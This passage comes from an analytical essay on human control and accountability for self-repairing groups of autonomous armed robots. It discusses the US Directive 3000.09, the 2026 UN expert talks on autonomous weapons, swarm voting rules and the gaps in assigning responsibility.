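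Swapped parts are easier to deal with if the army limits the swaps. Twenty robots and twenty cameras can form 400 pairs, which a team could test in about 67 hours at ten minutes each. Somebody could then vouch for any camera swap. If the robots may also exchange twenty guns, there are 8,000 combinations, and testing them all would take more than 1,300 hours. To keep tracing possible, an army could allow only the swaps it has tested.

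A group can also meet one condition and not the other, so a person may be clearly responsible for robots that nobody controls. When the ceasefire began at two in the afternoon, the officer knew that her robots would go on shooting, and why. Their acts could be traced to her and to whoever approved the mission. But the robots could no longer respond to her reasons, which had changed after contact ended.

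The account does not specify whose reasons the robots should track, so armies have to decide. If the engineers who programmed the "block road" command assumed a battle, but the officer giving it only wants to turn trucks back, robots that shoot at a truck are tracking the engineers' reasons. The officer's reasons are the better choice because she has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful at the time.

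### Is the phrase too vague?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock between states. To people who want a total ban, it can mean a hand on the trigger, while to others, an engineer who programs part of the targeting during development already exercises some control, even if the weapon makes its own decisions in battle.

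Defenders of the phrase can reply that states can give it content, for example by limiting how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover. States may still disagree about those limits, but the disagreement would be about weapons, and a different word wouldn't end it. A weaker defense is that the law of war is full of general terms, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality, which officers apply without being given a number. Those officers have many past cases to guide them, while there are hardly any for autonomous weapons.

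Holland Michel also finds the phrase too passive, because an army can have a stop button and a responsible chain of command without requiring anyone to pay attention. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, undistracted and aware of her own tiredness and bias. For instance, she might have to confirm from another source that no civilians are near a target before the weapon's display lets her approve the attack. He credits Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute with a similar proposal, "meaningful human deliberation".

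This would limit the size of a robot group. If such a check takes two minutes and the twenty valley robots propose ten attacks an hour, the officer spends twenty minutes of every hour checking. A hundred robots at the same rate would need a hundred minutes of checking per hour, which one person can't provide. Holland Michel would probably regard this limit as an advantage, since he thinks nobody can rush a mindful act. But his standard describes a person who is following events, and nobody is following them from noon until six the next morning. The standard would either rule out the night's attacks or apply only to the decision to launch.

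His complaint about passivity is strongest where people approve attacks without examining them. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani cite reports from the war in Gaza about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as possible targets. According to these reports, operators spent about twenty seconds on each person, and about one in ten was wrongly marked. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied that it was a list of people to attack.

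Lavender didn't fire anything, so the reports concern human approval in general, not robot groups. They show that a rule requiring approval isn't enough, but they don't refute the demand for meaningful control, which Article 36 framed to exclude this sort of approval. Inspectors can't tell from a log of clicks whether an operator was paying attention, but they can check how often she refused. If one proposal in ten is wrong and she has approved a thousand in a row, she can't have been checking them properly. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this kind of failure the most pressing ethical risk, because commanders may use the machine as a pretext for giving up their own judgement.

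### The American directive

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, instead requires that weapons let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Mako and Al-Thani, writing in May 2026, still treat the directive's 2023 update as current.

The directive sets no fixed level of human judgment. The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each shot. The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although people often think it does.

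It does set conditions that would affect the valley group. The robots would have to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If they couldn't, they would have to break off or ask the operator for more instructions. The US Congressional Research Service (2024) adds that the controls must be "readily understandable" to trained operators.

The 2012 edition also barred weapons on uncrewed vehicles that attack only targets a person has selected from picking new targets by themselves if they lost contact. This rule didn't cover weapons designed to choose their own targets, so it would not have stopped the valley robots at noon. Control over those robots would have to depend on the limits on time and area.

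Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. Self-repair makes this requirement hard to meet because, read strictly, it would mean retesting a robot in the middle of a battle if the robot adopted a new gait. The Pentagon could reply that testers had already examined the repair procedure, so a robot that follows it hasn't changed in any way that matters. This is convincing for a tested camera swap, but much less so for a gait that the robot has just worked out from a new model of its own body.

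Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. The directive also exempts mines, so it might not cover a successor to the Self-Healing Minefield if the Pentagon classified the device as a mine.

The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can withdraw it. Mako and Al-Thani report that in a recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the department resisted extra contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models.

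### What the UN experts agreed

International rules would be harder for one government to change, but also harder to agree on. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their group of experts in 2023 to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore work out what the rules might contain without deciding whether they would be binding.

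The definition they adopted in September 2026 matters for robot groups because it describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new wording may cover much looser networks, in which one machine finds a target, another checks it and a third attacks. Since these roles can change, people can't always tell in advance which machines make up the weapon. In the valley, the weapon might be robots 5 and 12 in the morning and robots 5 and 11 after a repair. But the experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same as the old.

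Sari worries that sensors may now need legal review merely because they could contribute to an attack. For a robot group, this would be an advantage, because reviewers who looked at robot 12 alone would not discover that it fires on sightings from robot 5.

In den Bosch described the agreed text to diplomats the following week, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and it specifies how people are to exercise them. People must also be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. For a group of robots that repairs itself, those circumstances should include the loss of half its members.

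The wording on control changed after the March draft, which called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to Mako and Al-Thani, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" that month and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In the later phrase, "control and human judgment", the word "human" no longer clearly applies to control, which may have made the text easier for the United States to accept. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless interprets the report as affirming that the law requires human control.

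The bigger loss was the requirement for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed the paragraph containing it in its comments on the July draft (ICRC (2026)). Human Rights Watch reports that the final text mentions none of these qualities, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Predictability and traceability correspond closely to two of the four abilities that make up human control: foreseeing what the robots will do and tracing their acts to a person. Self-repair damages these two abilities most.

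Even the remaining text may require little. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that it understood the references to control as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control. It added that robots could still act by themselves within limits a person had authorised, for instance to navigate or protect themselves. Self-protection could be taken to include a valley robot shooting at anyone who approaches it.

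### Two more years of talks

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Early on 21 November, the parties settled for a mandate to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports.

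Russia led the opposition to a treaty mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. In September its delegate had told the other parties that existing law fully covers these weapons, that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Russia could then count choosing a search area before launch as sufficient control over a drone without a radio.

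The United States also argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap its forces against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain responsible in any case. The first argument has some force, since a warship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different rules. But states could write different rules for different situations, and if an army wants limits, a treaty would make its enemies more likely to accept them too.

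The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian lorry loaded with shells is military only because of its use, so the valley robots would have to let it pass. They could still attack an army truck, and kill its driver, if the group was predictable enough to avoid the ban, which it might not be after several days of losses and repairs.

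The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In *Box V* (2026), it told the experts in March that responsibility requires meaningful human control. The ceasefire case suggests that this claim is slightly too strong, because the officer and her superiors can be held responsible for launching robots they couldn't stop. But the campaign is right that an army can't make up for lost control by naming somebody to blame.

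Treaty supporters could also bypass a deadlocked forum, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. The countries whose armies have the most advanced robots would probably not join a treaty made this way, at least at first.

### Who answers for a group's decision

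Oktenli argues that responsibility depends on how a swarm combines its members' readings into one action, and that engineers and commanders choose this method long before the swarm flies. He describes three designs. In a small group where every member must meet its own threshold before the group attacks, investigators can follow a chain of separate confirmations. In a large operation that succeeds if enough drones get through, responsibility is spread across the whole group. Where one drone leads and the rest follow, investigators can easily trace the decision to the leader, but an enemy can mislead the whole swarm by misleading that one drone.

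Armies may not choose the design that is easiest to investigate, as a numerical example shows. Five robots look at a vehicle. Each recognises a military truck 90 per cent of the time and mistakes an ambulance for a military truck 10 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks a military truck | Attacks an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.001% |
| At least three must agree | 99% | 0.9% |
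| One leading robot decides | 90% | 10% |

Requiring all five robots to agree protects the ambulance best, but it lets two of every five trucks pass. An army would be tempted to require only three votes. If four of the five robots then misread an ambulance, investigators can't say that any one of them caused the attack, because the other three votes would still have been enough to fire. Investigators should question whoever decided that three votes were enough.

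Repair can change the voting rule. If two of the five robots are destroyed and the software lowers the requirement from three votes to two, the chance of attacking an ambulance rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent, although each surviving robot works as well as before. If the software keeps the requirement at three votes, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the group misses more than a quarter of the trucks. Somebody has to choose between these rules before launch, and the officer should know about the choice.

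Oktenli wants the legal review of a new weapon to cover such rules, and he thinks reviewers should be able to say where human judgement enters in each mode of operation. This seems right. His claim that the design with separate thresholds is easy to trace holds for the Ukrainian drone teams he mentions, because people gave the confirmations. If software applied all five thresholds, there would be five records but no human decision to trace.

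Records help if nobody can alter them and they show when the robots disagreed, how confident each was and when it voted. Oktenli points out that they can't show whether the group's picture of its surroundings was accurate. If an enemy gradually distorts that picture over several weeks, the records will still look orderly.

Even with complete records, there may be nobody to punish. Prosecutors of war crimes generally have to prove that the accused acted knowingly, or at least recklessly, and an engineer who made an honest mistake did neither. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave nobody accountable, whether or not AI caused them. An army could reduce such cases by making it an offence to launch a group of robots without knowing how it reassigns targets, or to skip the tests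 on swapped parts. Both offences concern what a person knew and did, so a court could judge them without deciding which of twenty robots was at fault.

The opposite danger is that the officer takes the blame for everything because she is the easiest person to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the officer followed her training, and nobody told her that two votes would be enough after losses, punishing her would not correct the rule. The state that sent the robots remains responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, whoever made the mistake. It can owe compensation to the families of the ambulance crew even if no court convicts anyone.
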